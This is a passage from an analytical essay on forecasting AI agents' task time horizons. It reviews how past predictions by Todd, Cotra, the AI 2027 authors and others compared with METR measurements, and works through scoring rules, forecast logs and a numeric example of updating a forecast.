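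Some wider evidence supports starting with the current trend. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a large tournament on existential risk, in which individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. However, many of the questions involved slow-moving quantities, which suit such an algorithm. The result also doesn't show how many years of data should count as "current", which was the main thing Greenblatt and Cotra had to decide.

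Todd also misjudged how percentage scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, the same amount of further progress takes it to 8%, not 6%, though this pattern breaks down as scores approach 100%. He predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult competition programming, by the end of 2026. His prediction was well above the average forecast, but the best score reached 53% by the end of 2025.

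Forecasters were more accurate on some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Where the median missed, it was too low, as Todd's forecast was. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%, and the best result was 72.6%. For the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, the median was 20 points too low.

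Skeptics who expected the trend to break did worse. One commenter in tdo's thread had predicted that agents would fall behind even the slower trend before they could do tasks of 8 to 16 hours. The prediction had the merit of being testable, and a result proved it wrong. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked forecasts based on extending METR's line, but its author added a note in 2026 saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

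### Where forecasters were too fast

The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* predicted an 80% horizon of four hours, about nine times the 27 minutes METR calculated for Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its calculations, which generally raised 80% horizons, but even double Opus 4.5's 27 minutes would be less than a quarter of the prediction.

tdo had already called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve in August 2025. One of the scenario's authors replied that the curve was a simplified version of the group's model, though he accepted that people could reasonably judge the group by it. He added that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the accelerating path in the full model. The group had also found a bug in how that model handled AI speeding up research. Fixing it made the model fit earlier results much better and GPT-5 slightly worse.

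The error looks smaller when measured in months. Agents passed three hours at 80% success in April 2026, so they reached four hours at least three months late, and probably not much later. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he checked, and cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it predicted. When horizons double every few months, a forecast can be wrong by a large factor on a given day and still be useful for planning over several years.

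Cotra's March forecast may have been an overcorrection. METR had just estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She was right about that, but getting from 12 hours to 100 takes about three doublings, and the 12-hour estimate was a single, very uncertain measurement. On METR's latest trend, a 40-hour horizon in November would grow to only about 52 hours by the end of December.

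She had added the condition "if we could measure this", which matters because the measurements disagree. METR's 40 hours comes from a new suite in which most human times are estimates. Converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours gives 107 to 160 hours for the best model in September, which would make her forecast correct. The tests on long tasks are more direct evidence, so "probably too fast" seems fair, but someone who preferred the index could argue that she was right.

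All of these forecasts are about performance on tests. According to Naam's figures, agents inside OpenAI had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on everyday work this autumn. The LEAP forecasters who expected three hours guessed too low for METR's suite, but their estimate would have been far too high for everyday work.

### Keeping a forecast current

Todd forecast that the 80% horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October he thought this was on track. METR's 40 hours at 50% success would correspond to about 7 to 10 hours at 80%, if the ratio from its 2025 paper still holds. Naam's conversion from the index gives 26.7 hours. Todd's forecast is therefore about right by the first estimate and far too low by the second.

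The way to prevent this is to write the scoring rule before the result comes in. For example:

*Take the longest 50% time horizon that METR has published on TH2 for any model released by December 31, 2027, with cheating counted as failure. Use METR's figure as it stands on March 31, 2028. If there is none, or METR says the suite can't measure that model reliably, leave the forecast unscored.*

The rule must specify the task suite because the same model's horizon can change when the suite changes, as GPT-5's did. The three-month delay leaves time for late measurements and for corrections like the one to Opus 4.6's horizon. The last condition covers a suite that has run out of hard tasks. According to METR's progress report, the expanded suite had nearly run out of them by February.

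The rule should also commit the forecaster to METR's published method. Otherwise, the forecaster could count many near misses as successes by choosing afterwards among the alternative curves that METR has tested.

Some forecasts name specific tasks instead of predicting a single number. For five other kinds of ability, Cotra chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She checked them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One of the easier tasks was to match an average ten-year-old at Pokémon or a comparably hard game, using a general-purpose scaffold and a model with no special training for the game. A forecaster could do the same for software by choosing one program that agents will probably be able to build by a given date and one that they probably won't. The conditions about training and scaffolds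 are also worth copying.

The next step is to keep a log that lists each new record-setting model with its release date, measured horizon and interval, the suite version, and the trend line's prediction for that date. The log should also include releases that METR did not measure, since one of them may have been the best model. When the forecast changes, the old number should stay in the log next to the new one, with the date and reason for the change. Cotra's March revision is informative because she published it alongside the January forecast and explained what had changed her mind.

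It is also worth deciding in advance which results would change the doubling time. Otherwise every surprising model is a temptation to redraw the line. These rules are one reasonable set:

| New information | Starting horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One record-setting model lands at least a doubling above or below the line | Move it part of the way | Keep |
| Two in a row do so on the same side, from different developers | Refit | Refit |
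| METR corrects the human times of existing tasks | Recalculate | Keep, unless long and short tasks change by different factors |
| METR changes the suite | Recalculate, using models tested on both suites | Refit on the new suite |
| A company reports faster progress internally | Keep | Keep, but give faster scenarios more weight |

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the third row, since adjusting the human times changed the horizons far more than it changed the doubling time. The exception is there because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

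People can still disagree about whether a rule written in advance has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report on Anthropic and thought the company had already crossed it. The threshold requires a judgment about the cause, and most of the evidence for that judgment is redacted. A rule based on published horizons is narrower, but outsiders can check whether it has been met.

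### One update with numbers

Suppose the trend line starts at 40 hours on November 20, 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. By early March 2027, it reaches 80 hours. METR then reports a new model with a horizon of 160 hours on TH2, one doubling above the line.

The forecaster first has to decide how far to believe the measurement. METR says the choice of tasks alone often makes its estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Suppose the line's prediction is uncertain by the same factor. The two figures then deserve equal weight, and the best estimate is their geometric mean:

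√(80 × 160) = 113 hours

For the hotel chain's 2,000-hour booking system, the wait for a 50% chance of success becomes:

3.6 × log2(2,000 ÷ 113) = 14.9 months after early March 2027, or early June 2028

The original date was late July 2028, so this model's strong result moves the forecast about eight weeks earlier. If the measurement were uncertain by a factor of four, it would get only a fifth of the weight, because the weight falls with the square of the error. The estimate would then be 92 hours, and the date would move about three weeks earlier.

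The horizon has also gone from 40 to 160 hours in 3.6 months, which is two doublings, or one every 1.8 months. Using that rate from 160 hours would bring the booking system forward to September 2027. But if both measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, the growth between them could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 doublings:

3.6 ÷ 3.4 = 1.1 months, and 3.6 ÷ 0.6 = 6 months

The old doubling time of 3.6 months is well inside this range, though the real range is somewhat narrower because errors in the tasks that affect both models equally cancel out. Under the rules in the table, the forecaster keeps 3.6 months and writes in the log: "March 2027: The first record was a doubling above the line. I raised the estimate from 80 to 113 hours and left the doubling time unchanged. The forecast for the booking system moved from July to June 2028."

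Suppose another developer releases a model in late June 2027 and METR measures its horizon at 480 hours, when the original line gave 160. This is the second record in a row that is at least one doubling above the line. Horizons have grown twelvefold in 7.2 months, or about 3.6 doublings, and the same uncertainty now gives a doubling time between 1.4 and 3.3 months. The old doubling time is outside that range, so the forecaster refits the line using all the records on TH2, not just the latest two.
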